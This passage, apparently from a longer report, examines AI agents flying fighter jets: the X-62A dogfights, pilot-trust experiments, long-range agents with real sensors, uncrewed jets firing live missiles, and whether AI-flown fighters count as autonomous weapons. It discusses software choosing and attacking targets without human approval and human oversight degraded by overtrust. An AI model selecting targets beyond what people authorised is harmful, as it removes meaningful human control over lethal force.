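Hefron said that asking who won did not capture what the team was testing, because the aim was to find out whether it could test AI agents safely in a dangerous kind of flying. That is a fair answer about the safety of the tests, but the win-loss record would be useful to anyone who wants to know whether an agent should replace a pilot.

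### Trust as ACE understood it

Hefron told Defense News that ACE and the X-62A programme were "really about building trust in responsible AI", and said dogfighting was not ACE's main purpose. DARPA planned to use the dogfight to measure, calibrate, increase and predict how far people trust an autonomous system in combat.

This plan arose because DARPA wanted one pilot to command several uncrewed aircraft while software flew the pilot's own aircraft through a fight. A pilot who keeps checking on the software can't attend to the larger battle. General Mark Kelly, a former head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, had warned that fighter pilots would resist uncrewed wingmen unless they were completely convinced the aircraft were safe and trustworthy.

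Officials used "trust" in two senses. Valpiani meant that the agent achieves the aim of the fight while complying with the written norms that human pilots follow. The researchers who worked with pilots meant the pilot's attitude toward the agent, which shows in whether the pilot lets it continue or takes over. These can differ, because a pilot can distrust an agent that obeys every rule or be comfortable with one that is about to make a mistake.

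Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system really is. If an agent flies safely in 95 fights out of 100, a pilot who never intervenes trusts it too much in five of them, and one who takes over in 50 trusts it too little in at least 45. A pilot who takes over exactly five times may still pick the wrong five. A programme that only makes pilots more trusting therefore doesn't calibrate their trust, and it may make them less safe.

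Operators were at their posts and were supposed to keep control over the Patriot air defence system's decisions to fire, but Patriot batteries were involved in a series of friendly-fire shootings that caused deaths. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, published by DSIAC, a US defence information centre, cites an analysis that attributes the shootings to excess trust in the system, which in effect made Patriot a fully autonomous weapon.

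### The trust experiments

ACE's trust research took place mainly at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which flies two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded the pilots' physical responses. The test flights began by March 2021, before any ACE agent had flown the X-62A.

The laboratory studied pilots' reactions without giving software the controls. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA's Virtual Dogfights* (2021) explains that a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions. To the pilot under study, it was as if the AI were flying. This was much safer than letting the AI fly, and it let the researchers use real motion and g-forces, which a ground simulator can't reproduce. But a human was still operating the controls, and if the pilots under study knew that, they may have been calmer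 than they would be with software alone.

Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who earned his doctorate at the University of Iowa, said that when a fight begins with the autonomy on, a pilot is "putting his or her life in the hands of an AI algorithm" (Corridor Business Journal's *UI flight expert briefs DARPA on AI in aerial combat*).

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports the laboratory's main result. The study examined whether a computer could measure a pilot's trust during a live dogfight, since earlier research had mostly asked people about it afterwards. Nine pilots each flew nine short combat scenes, working on a mission-management task while monitoring the agent that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded where the pilots looked, their mental workload and how well they did the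 management task.

From these data the researchers drew three possible signs of trust:

- whether the pilot disengaged the agent;
- the cross-check ratio, which is roughly how much of the pilot's looking went to checking on the agent;
- mental workload, calculated as the flight went on.

The researchers checked the signs of trust against traditional questionnaires and concluded that a computer could measure trust in real time. This is useful because an aircraft that can detect a pilot's distrust could tell the pilot more about what the agent is doing. But nine people is a small sample. Air Force test pilots flew in the L-29 programme, and much of a test pilot's job is watching unfamiliar systems for faults, so ordinary squadron pilots might well behave differently.

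Highland and colleagues also say they had not yet calibrated their trust measurements by sorting them into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust. The signs of trust they recorded aren't enough to do this, because a pilot who rarely looks at the agent may be rightly confident, careless, or too busy with the other task. To tell these apart, researchers also need to know how well the agent was flying at that moment and whether it was about to go wrong.

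A pilot's workload may also depend on what is happening in the fight. Thompson (2022), in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft*, a master's thesis from the same university, tried to find which parts of a dogfight strain a pilot who isn't flying. Possible factors included the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the amount of information in the cockpit. If a close pass raises every pilot's workload, high workload during one is weak evidence of distrust.

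In late January 2023 the Test Pilot School hosted DARPA's ACE Trust Capstone, which used simulators to gauge how well pilots and agents were aligned. DARPA planned to follow it with flights in the X-62A later that year to calibrate trust. Neither DARPA nor the school appears to have published results from the simulator event or from any such flights, so it is not known whether the pilots who rode in the X-62A trusted its agents the right amount.

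The next published result came in January 2026. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other work. Pilots flew live combat manoeuvres and did combat-related tasks with and without the system. With it, they performed the tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload.

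That is encouraging for ACE's idea of a pilot who manages a battle while software flies. But the autonomy was simulated, so the experiment is weak evidence of how pilots would respond to a real agent's mistakes. More trust is an improvement only if pilots trusted the autonomy too little before. The effect on attention is easier to judge, because doing the other tasks better with less effort is a gain as long as the pilot still notices when the agent goes wrong.

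Calibration also requires a record of how often the agent fails, and for the X-62A's agents that record is secret. The pilots in the programme may have seen it. Without it, outside researchers can't compare the pilots' trust with the agents' performance.

### What the flights did not test

The agents manoeuvred for simulated shots, and no one fired a weapon. The flights could therefore show whether an agent reached a position from which the weapon model allowed a shot, but not whether a real missile or burst of gunfire would have hit. They also left out most of the decision to shoot, because an agent facing a single known opponent doesn't have to work out whether the aircraft is hostile or whether anyone has authorised an attack.

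The agent received the opponent's position as data and did not have to sense it. Search writes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Being given the position matters a great deal in a dogfight, where a pilot who loses sight of the opponent for a few seconds may lose the fight. The human pilot in the other F-16 could lose sight of the opponent, at least when relying on eyesight, but an agent supplied with position data could not. Even a tied score would therefore overstate how well the agent would do if it had to find its opponent. The Air Force has since ordered a radar for the X-62A, as The Aviationist (2026) reports.

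The crewed F-16 was also cooperative in that its pilot started from an agreed position and flew within a test plan, with other people's safety to consider. An enemy would look for a weakness in the agent and keep exploiting it. The public record does not show whether the pilots over Edwards looked for weaknesses or what they found.

The agents also flew only one type of aircraft. AFRL says the X-62A behaved as an F-16 in the December tests, and its crewed opponent in 2023 was also an F-16. The fights didn't show how well an agent would handle an aircraft that turns worse or accelerates better than its opponent. This matters because the Air Force does not plan to put these agents mainly into F-16s. Kendall said its planned uncrewed aircraft could fight close in but were more oriented towards attacks at longer range.

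Someone aboard could always stop the agent. Speakers in DARPA's video said the X-62A's unusual safety features let the team take bigger technical risks. The flights could not show how often, over thousands of hours, failures would occur that a safety pilot would need to catch.

The published fights also had one aircraft on each side. In April 2024 Hefron said that a dogfight in which a human and an AI pilot worked together was still a future milestone. ACE had aimed for human-machine teamwork from the start, but by then the team had shown in the air only that an agent could fight alone.

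### The case for a real advance

Still, the flights were arguably a considerable achievement. Less than four years after the first contest's agents were crashing in a simulator, learned agents were flying a real jet around another jet, with people in both. Javorsek had warned in 2021 that earlier efforts were "brittle" when moved to real aircraft because their software relied too much on quirks of the simulator. ACE's agents also encountered differences between simulation and flight, but officials reported no collisions, emergency takeovers or broken training rules.

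The type of control was also new. Kohler calls this the first use of machine learning in flight-critical systems. Until then, according to Valpiani, the military had used automation for predictable parts of flight with known rules, such as the system that pulls a jet up before it hits the ground. An opponent in a dogfight reacts to each move and tries to be hard to predict. The position data made the agent's task much easier, but it still had to respond to a human pilot's choices at a closing speed that left little room for mistakes. Supplying the data also let the engineers test whether an agent could fly the fight before they added the separate problem of finding the opponent.

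The safety result doesn't depend on the secret scores. Even if the agents had lost every fight, the team would have learned that it could safely fly a fighter controlled by a frequently changing neural network near a crewed aircraft. Reporters saw one of these flights, although they could not see the software's data. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Copp that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The team found the unexpected behaviour and the gaps from simulation only in flight, which supports his view.

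The flights' lessons about loading new software, checking it and limiting what it can do should carry over to other aircraft. But the lessons about pointing a jet at an opponent whose position is known are of little use for recognising an enemy or choosing a target. Gray's further claim, that every lesson applies to any task you could give an autonomous system, is therefore too strong.

Search, who calls ACE's progress "groundbreaking", says it took tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of experts to achieve on a single, hand-crafted aircraft.

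The flights also did not solve the problem of approving such software for ordinary use. Valpiani said in the DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems, because the agents are hard to understand and verify. In 2024, a learned agent could therefore fly a fighter in an experiment with safety pilots on board, but it could not be approved for use in a squadron's aircraft.

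## Can learned agents fight with real sensors, at long range and in teams?

The US Air Force wants its uncrewed combat aircraft to attack mainly from long range, so an agent that can only dogfight would have limited use in them. The agents in the X-62A's mock dogfights also knew exactly where their opponent was. In beyond-visual-range combat, software has to rely on sensor data that may be late, wrong or missing. DARPA started its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) to deal with this. According to DARPA's *AIR* page, earlier research had avoided several problems that need solving, including real sensors, larger battles, changing conditions and deception.

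### Why distance makes the fight harder

In the 2020 simulator, a policy could choose its next command from the latest state information alone, because it covered nearly everything that mattered. A radar gives intermittent measurements with errors in them, and it sees nothing outside its field of view. The agent has to remember what it has seen and estimate the rest. Researchers write this estimate as a belief, which gives a probability to every possible situation. Each new measurement changes it:

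b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

- b(s) is the probability the agent gave to situation s before the measurement.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that s turns into s′ when the agent gives command a.
- P(o | s′) is the chance that the sensors would report o if s′ were the true situation.
- The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The calculation moves the old estimate forward in time and then gives more weight to the situations that best fit the new measurement. A neural network rarely does this explicitly, but one with some memory of past measurements can learn to do something similar. It can do so only for sensors and opponents like those in its training. Without new measurements the estimate soon becomes useless, because an opponent flying at 600 miles an hour can be anywhere within five miles of its last known position after 30 seconds.

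An infrared sensor detects a target's heat without emitting a signal that might warn it, but it measures direction much better than distance. A faint spot that hardly moves across the view could be a nearby aircraft on a collision course or a distant one flying almost any course. Two aircraft that see the spot from different places can work out its distance, and so can one aircraft if it manoeuvres for a while.

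An enemy can add to the confusion by jamming. Noise can hide a target's distance, and deceptive signals can create false targets. Engineers can put jamming into the training simulator, but only the kinds they know about or can imagine, and an enemy has good reason to keep its best techniques secret until a war.

Missiles make decisions hard to time. The AIM-120, the US Air Force's standard long-range air-to-air missile, flies towards the point where it should meet the target. The launching aircraft sends it corrections in flight, and near the end the missile switches on its own radar.

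Suppose two fighters 30 miles apart fly head-on at 600 miles an hour each, and one fires a missile that averages 2,000 miles an hour (a round number for illustration). The missile and its target approach each other at 2,600 miles an hour and meet after about 42 seconds. If the missile's radar can find the target from 10 miles away, the shooter has to keep tracking the target for the first 28 seconds, by which time the aircraft are about 21 miles apart. If the target instead turns away at launch, the missile gains on it at only 1,400 miles an hour and needs 77 seconds to reach it. A real missile's motor burns out early in the flight, so by then the missile might be too slow to catch the target.

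Firing early gives the target time to escape, but waiting brings the shooter closer to the opponent's missiles. After firing, the shooter has to choose between guiding the missile and turning away from any the opponent has fired.

This choice is also hard to learn because the result takes so long to arrive. Deciding less often should help, as it did for Lockheed Martin's policy selector. With Lockheed's discount factor, the reward for a hit 42 seconds after the shot shrinks to about 1.5 per cent of its full value at ten decisions a second, but only to about two thirds at one decision a second.

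Before any of this, someone or something has to identify the target. Friendly aircraft carry transponders that reply to a coded signal, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or an airliner. Suppose an identification system correctly labels 95 per cent of enemy aircraft and mistakes 5 per cent of all others for enemies. If nine contacts in ten are enemies, about one in 170 of the aircraft it labels hostile is not an enemy. If only half are enemies, the figure is one in 20. Because the error rate depends on the mix of traffic as well as the equipment, an agent would also have to know what traffic to expect, which can change during a mission.

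The number of possible decisions grows quickly as aircraft are added. Two fighters can divide their first shots between two opponents in four ways, while four fighters facing four opponents have 256 ways. Teammates also have to stay clear of each other and share what they see over data links that the enemy may jam. Training is harder too, because a reward for the team's win doesn't show which aircraft's actions led to it. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School during the X-62A dogfights and later ran AIR for DARPA, told Aerospace America that a new human pilot needs perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four against four.

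Long range makes some things easier for an agent. It doesn't have to keep the aircraft's nose within a degree of the target, so small errors in the simulated flight model matter less. Aircraft many miles apart are also unlikely to collide, which makes tests safer. In 2016, the rule-based system ALPHA could already challenge an expert in simulated missile fights. At long range, knowing what is out there is therefore probably harder for an agent than flying the aircraft.

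### What has flown

Governments and companies usually announce who was aboard such a flight but seldom explain how they made the software. In every test below with an opponent or a target, the organisers chose it beforehand, so the software did not have to tell friend from enemy.

| Flights | Opponent or target | Software | Aboard | Who decided on the shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, long-range agents, December 2022 | One simulated aircraft | Learned; method undisclosed | Safety pilots | Unknown; any shot was simulated |
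| Gripen E, May–June 2025 | Simulated aircraft, then a real Gripen D | Learned by reinforcement learning | One pilot | The pilot, on the agent's cue; simulated |
| Kizilelma (Turkey), late 2025 | A real target drone | Undisclosed | Nobody | Unknown |
| MQ-28 (Australia), December 2025 | A real target drone | Undisclosed | Nobody | People, who gave high-level commands |
| X-62A, HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | A real T-38 | "AI agents"; training undisclosed | Almost certainly a crew of two | No shot reported |
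| VENOM F-16, July 2026 | None reported | Trained in simulation; developers undisclosed | A test pilot | No shot reported |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | A digital target | Undisclosed | Nobody | A human operator |
| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | A digital target | Undisclosed | Nobody | A human operator, under Air Force policy |

AFRL's long-range agents shared the X-62A's 12 flights of December 2022 with ACE's dogfighting agents. AFRL has not published how many of the flights tested its agents, how often they won or how good their information about the simulated opponent was. Valpiani has since described the information in DARPA's X-62A flights as "perfect", and AFRL's was probably similar. An official from AFRL's programme said engineers had trained the agents on high-performance computers and needed flights to find out how far simulation differed from reality. The flights showed that engineers could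 update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, which is useful to a test programme but gives little evidence about how well the agents fought.

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa later flew an agent for long-range combat in one of the university's L-29 jets, again against a virtual opponent. The agent commanded heading, speed and altitude, according to Defense and Munitions. These commands are much coarser than the stick and rudder commands of the 2020 agents, and they suit a fight in which each decision can take a second or more. Each flight had eight test cases, ranging from head-on fights to supporting a missile in flight and defeating an incoming one.

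The Have Remy flights of 2025, in which agents on the X-62A tried to evade simulated missiles, tested defense more thoroughly but did not show how well an agent defends itself. Participants told Aerospace America that some scenarios had no escape, and that they wanted to find out whether the training method transferred to a real jet, not whether the agents dodged every missile.

### Sweden and China

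In 2025, Saab, the Swedish manufacturer of the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a German defence software company, tested Helsing's long-range agent, Centaur, on a Gripen E. Saab announced in June that Centaur had flown three times between 28 May and 3 June. The pilot handed over control, and Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft through simulated beyond-visual-range fights and cued the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D. Sweden's defence procurement agency commissioned the project.

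Helsing says Centaur was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. The Gripen E has a single seat, so unlike the X-62A it had no second person aboard to watch the agent. Saab sells the Gripen E to air forces, and the aircraft flew a learned long-range agent against a real aircraft almost a year before the American flights with a real sensor. Saab designed it so that engineers could change the tactical software without touching the code that keeps it flying, which made such a trial easier. The companies did not publish wins and losses, so the flights are better evidence that the agent could operate in the aircraft than that it fought well.

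Reports of Chinese tests have weaker sources. In June 2021 *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, reported that an AI opponent had shot down Fang Guoyu, a fighter group leader, in a simulator. The story drew on the Chinese military's press and gave no rules, scores or description of the software, so outsiders can't judge the result from it.

In March 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese journal paper by Huang Juntao and colleagues that described a real dogfight between two small drones. An AI flew one, a person on the ground flew the other, and the AI won in about 90 seconds. This is better evidence because the researchers published their work for other specialists. But a pilot on the ground can't see or feel much of what a pilot in a cockpit can, and a small drone behaves very differently from a fighter. Neither report is evidence about a full-size jet, long-range combat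 or an agent that has to find its opponent with military sensors.

### A real sensor on the X-62A

In April 2026, in a programme called HAVE HEAT, the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin gave the X-62A's agents live data from a sensor that air forces already use. The aircraft carried Lockheed's Legion Pod, an infrared search-and-track sensor, which tracked a real T-38 jet trainer. An agent used the data to fly the X-62A into "a tactical intercept position" (Lockheed Martin, *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept*, 2026). The aircraft made 27 intercepts over eight flights.

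A photograph in The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) shows Rachel Kinard, the school's director of research, and Lieutenant Colonel Philip Downing, a test squadron commander, leaving for a HAVE HEAT mission. The caption doesn't identify their aircraft, but the X-62A almost certainly had a crew for this mission, as it has in its other AI tests.

HAVE HEAT is the best public American evidence that an agent can fly a fighter using data from a real sensor, but it is easy to read too much into the 27 intercepts. Neither Lockheed nor the Air Force has said how many the agents attempted. Even if there were only 27 attempts and all succeeded, an agent that failed one time in ten would have a 6 per cent chance of matching that record. The announcements also leave out the distances and whether the T-38 flew a steady course or tried to escape. An intercept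 is easier than a fight, because the target need not be trying to shoot back.

Lockheed generated the agents with its Supermassive system. It says that integrating them with the X-62A and testing them on the ground took three months, but it has not said how Supermassive trains agents. Lockheed's Have Remy agents had learned in randomised simulations the year before, so these agents were probably also produced by machine learning.

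Kohler reports that the Test Pilot School will add a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, to the X-62A, along with more computing power and modern data links. The Aviationist quotes an earlier Air Force request in which agents would process the radar's raw data and control it directly, including in modes that people can't use. Unlike the dogfighting agents, these agents would have to choose where to look as well as where to fly, because a radar that concentrates on one part of the sky covers less of the rest.

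### VENOM and AIR

AIR tests its agents in the VENOM F-16s. DARPA has wanted long-range teams from the start. Its request for proposals asked for agents that could fly live multi-aircraft missions, first in F-16s with a human on the loop and then in drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022).

One technical part of the programme covers agents that can coordinate several aircraft in uncertain conditions, and the other covers fast models of combat that include uncertainty and improve automatically as more data arrives. Agents need fast models because they learn from a huge number of simulated fights, and a detailed simulation of radar, jamming and missiles may run too slowly to provide that many. BAE Systems' *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024) announced a $4 million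 contract for the first phase and likewise stated that reliable performance takes a vast amount of data and rapid testing.

In June 2026, pilots began VENOM flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida to check that the modified aircraft worked properly. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an agent first took control about a month later. A test pilot took off, handed over to the agent and took the controls back to land. DARPA (2026) announced the flight on 16 July. By then it had spent more than $132 million on AIR and had been developing the kit for a little over three years, while agents trained through thousands of hours of simulation. DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America which companies had developed the agents.

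The planned flights follow the order in which human pilots learn:

1. basic flying;
2. dogfighting;
3. one against one at growing distances, first within sight and then beyond it;
4. two against two, where the agents also have to communicate, share out targets and stay clear of each other;
5. four against four.

At some point the agents will also face electronic warfare and use simulated missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who led the pilot-trust study at Iowa and took over AIR from Valpiani in July, has confirmed to Shephard that the program plans to go from single aircraft to several. Announced flights have involved only single aircraft, but AIR agents have flown two-against-two intercepts in simulation. Li and Castor's *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics* examines whether machine learning could predict who would win them.

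Valpiani told Aerospace America that VENOM agents would have the same sensors, communications and gaps in knowledge as human pilots, whereas all earlier DARPA and Air Force research had simulated part of what a pilot experiences. HAVE HEAT had already used a live sensor in April, but the Air Force did not make it public until August. VENOM still differs from the earlier research in its aircraft, because it uses jets from the fleet.

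His public statements about the work still to be done differ in tone. In DARPA's announcement he wrote that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI" in the confusion of modern war. He told Aerospace America that the coming flights would explore how well agents cope with uncertainty, deception and degraded equipment, and called them "kind of the final step in proving out the technology". The first, more cautious statement fits the record better. When he made both, the agents had only just begun flying the VENOM jets, and every stage from dogfighting to four against four was still ahead. Even if the agents complete the plan, they will have used simulated missiles against other Americans in a test.

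### Uncrewed jets and live missiles

DARPA plans to pass AIR's agents on to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two of the programme's designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 (prototype YFQ-42A) and Anduril's FQ-44 (prototype YFQ-44A). It plans to have more than 150 combat-capable aircraft from the programme by the end of the decade, and *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) gives a target of at least 500 by 2032. The Air Force buys the software that flies the missions separately from the aircraft, so it could later replace today's software with AIR's agents.

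Both prototypes have fired a live AIM-120. The YFQ-44A fired one from a rail under its wing over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. In November, over the Navy's China Lake range, the YFQ-42A became the first of these aircraft to fire from an internal weapons bay, which keeps an aircraft's radar signature smaller than carrying missiles outside (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

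In both tests, the aircraft fired a real missile at a digital target. The shots could show that the aircraft released the missile safely and communicated with it. The Air Force had prepared for this with earlier flights carrying inert missiles. The shots could not show whether the missile would have hit a real target or whether the aircraft could have found one with its own sensors.

In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes Anduril's account of the July shot, in which the company's Lattice software received the target's track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage it, and the aircraft fired. None of those steps requires a learned policy, and neither Anduril nor the Air Force has said that one was used.

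Turkey and Australia had gone further with the missile itself. In late 2025 a Turkish Kizilelma launched two missiles, one at a real target drone. In December an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. The MQ-28 flew with crewed Super Hornets and an E-7, a radar aircraft that passed along the target data. People then gave the MQ-28 the authority to engage and fire. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* reports that they gave high-level commands instead of steering the aircraft. Boeing and the Australian government have not released the full control scheme or said which sensors the aircraft relied on just before launch. A real hit is stronger evidence about the weapon than a shot at a digital target, but it is no better evidence about learned tactics.

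The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's major weapons programmes, said the test had confirmed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements agree if the operator picks the target and the software handles the steps that follow, as Anduril says happened in July. They would be harder to reconcile if the parameters covered any hostile aircraft in an area, because the software would then choose among them. The Air Force has not published how broad the parameters can be.

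## Is an AI-flown fighter an autonomous weapon?

Under the definitions that governments use most, a fighter is an autonomous weapon if its software chooses what to attack and then attacks it. Whether a person or software flies the aircraft hardly matters. No aircraft that learned agents are known to have flown so far meets these definitions. An armed version could meet them, depending on how its operators gave it a target.

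### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense sets out its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 original, describes the 2023 version as the first major update in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, which the directive calls operator-supervised. Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a weapon would still count as autonomous if a second program approved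 the first one's shots.

The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those the operator has selected, guide the weapon and control the "timing of when to fire".

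The directive may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one.

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took the position that autonomous weapons are those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A person switches the weapon on, and it later strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile. That person doesn't pick the particular target and may not know exactly when or where the weapon will strike.

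The newest definition comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Their report of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components "operating together". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

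Before the group adopted this text, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how members had understood it. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that "is capable of" applies to everything after it and that a system's purpose or primary function does not matter. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, also made clear that being usable without killing anyone does not exclude a weapon from the description. On that reading, a fighter able to shoot down crewed aircraft would not fall outside the description just because it was fighting only drones.

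The description is not legally binding. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion would not settle the open issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. On 18 November, during the conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) called on states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that the member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts will go on drafting rules until 2028 and will recommend whether those rules should have legal force, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*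 (2026).

### Where flying fits in

An air fight involves six jobs, and people and software can divide them in almost any way:

1. Finding: detecting another aircraft and keeping track of it.
2. Identifying: working out what it is and whose side it is on.
3. Choosing: settling on that aircraft as the one to attack.
4. Manoeuvring: flying to a position from which a weapon can hit it.
5. Deciding to fire: judging that the moment has come.
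6. Firing: releasing the weapon and, if it is a missile, guiding it.

None of the definitions mentions manoeuvring. Under the US directive, the job that matters is choosing the target. Software could do the other five jobs and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous, as long as an operator had selected the target. A fighter flown by an agent, however well, would therefore not be an autonomous weapon if a person chose the opponent. A fighter with a human at the controls would be one if its missile system picked and attacked targets by itself.

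Choosing a target isn't always a single decision, though. Aurel Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that people do some of the selecting even for highly autonomous weapons. They decide which class of object to attack, build the profile the weapon will look for and set how close a match must be. Software then checks whether a particular object detected by the sensors fits the profile. In Sari's example, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in view is one "rather than an ice-cream van". In the air, a person can settle beforehand that enemy fighters are lawful targets, but someone or something still has to establish that a given radar contact is an enemy fighter and not an airliner.

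### The test aircraft and three armed versions

The table applies the US and UN texts to the tests, to some hypothetical armed fighters and to a few older weapons.

| System | Who chooses the opponent | Who decides when to fire | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 simulation | The organisers | The agent, by pointing | No weapon existed |
| X-62A dogfights | The organisers | No live weapon | No |
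| HAVE HEAT intercepts | The organisers | No shot reported | No |
| Armed fighter, a person approves each shot | A person | A person | No, if it can't fire without approval |
| Armed fighter, a person names one opponent | A person | The agent | No |
| Armed fighter, a person names a formation | A person names the group, and the agent picks the order | The agent | No |
| Armed fighter, told to attack any hostile aircraft in an area | The agent | The agent | Yes |
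| Homing missile | The pilot | The pilot | No |
| Phalanx ship gun in automatic mode | The system | The system | Yes under the US text, probably under the UN's |
| Harpy loitering munition | The system | The system | Yes |

The simulator used in the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials had no trigger, so an agent fired by pointing its aircraft at the opponent. Manoeuvring, deciding to fire and firing were therefore a single action, which may be why the contest looked so much like a demonstration of an autonomous weapon. The agents never chose a target, because there was only one other aircraft. A real gun that fired whenever something crossed its cone of fire would also hit a wingman who flew through it. Engineers arming a real jet would have to add a trigger, and the 2020 scores give no evidence about whether an agent would know when not to fire.

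The X-62A carried no live weapon, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms. Safety pilots would not have exempted an armed aircraft, because the directive expressly covers armed platforms with people aboard.

In the HAVE HEAT flights of April 2026, software did part of the work of finding the target, because the agent used a real sensor's track. But the organisers had supplied the target, a T-38 whose identity everyone knew, so the agent flew to a good position against an aircraft that people had already chosen.

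An armed AI-flown fighter is easiest to classify when a person approves each shot. Anduril says an operator ordered the engagement in the YFQ-44A's live missile shot in July 2026, which fits this case. The UN description complicates the classification because it depends on what a system can do. If the same software could also choose and attack targets without approval, the aircraft might fall within that description even if its operators always required approval. Its makers would have to be able to show that the software had no such mode or that the mode was locked.

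Human approval can also provide very little control, as the friendly-fire shootdowns by Patriot batteries suggest. A person who approves everything the software recommends still satisfies the wording of all three definitions.

**A person names one opponent, and the agent fires when it can.** Under the US directive this is semi-autonomous, because timing is one of the functions that software may control. The UN text also does not count it as an autonomous weapon, because the people carrying out the attack have determined the target. Many people would still call it one, because software makes the final decision to shoot. The ICRC's position is less clear, because the user knows which aircraft the weapon will attack but not exactly when or where.

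This classification holds only while the agent keeps track of the right aircraft. If two similar fighters cross while the agent has lost sight of both, it could pick up the wrong one and fire at a target no person chose. Sari uses "individuation" for the last step of target verification, which confirms that the thing about to be hit is the thing someone decided to hit. In a named-opponent system, the software would have to repeat that confirmation throughout the fight. A cautious design would stop it from firing after any break in the track until a person had confirmed the target again.

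This danger existed before learned agents. During a naval exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6 that was towing the gun's practice target. Both crew members ejected safely.

**The agent chooses among opponents.** The answer depends on how the commander describes the opponents. In den Bosch explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. If a commander tells an agent to attack the four aircraft now approaching from the north, the agent can decide which to shoot first and still fall outside the UN description. The US directive gives the same result because it allows software to rank targets that an operator has already selected. If the commander tells the agent to attack any hostile fighter within fifty miles, the agent is choosing within a class,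 and the aircraft is an autonomous weapon under all three definitions.

The difference could disappear quickly in a fight. A fifth aircraft might join the four, or two might leave and return with others. An agent limited to the original four would need permission to fire at any new aircraft, even one that was attacking it.

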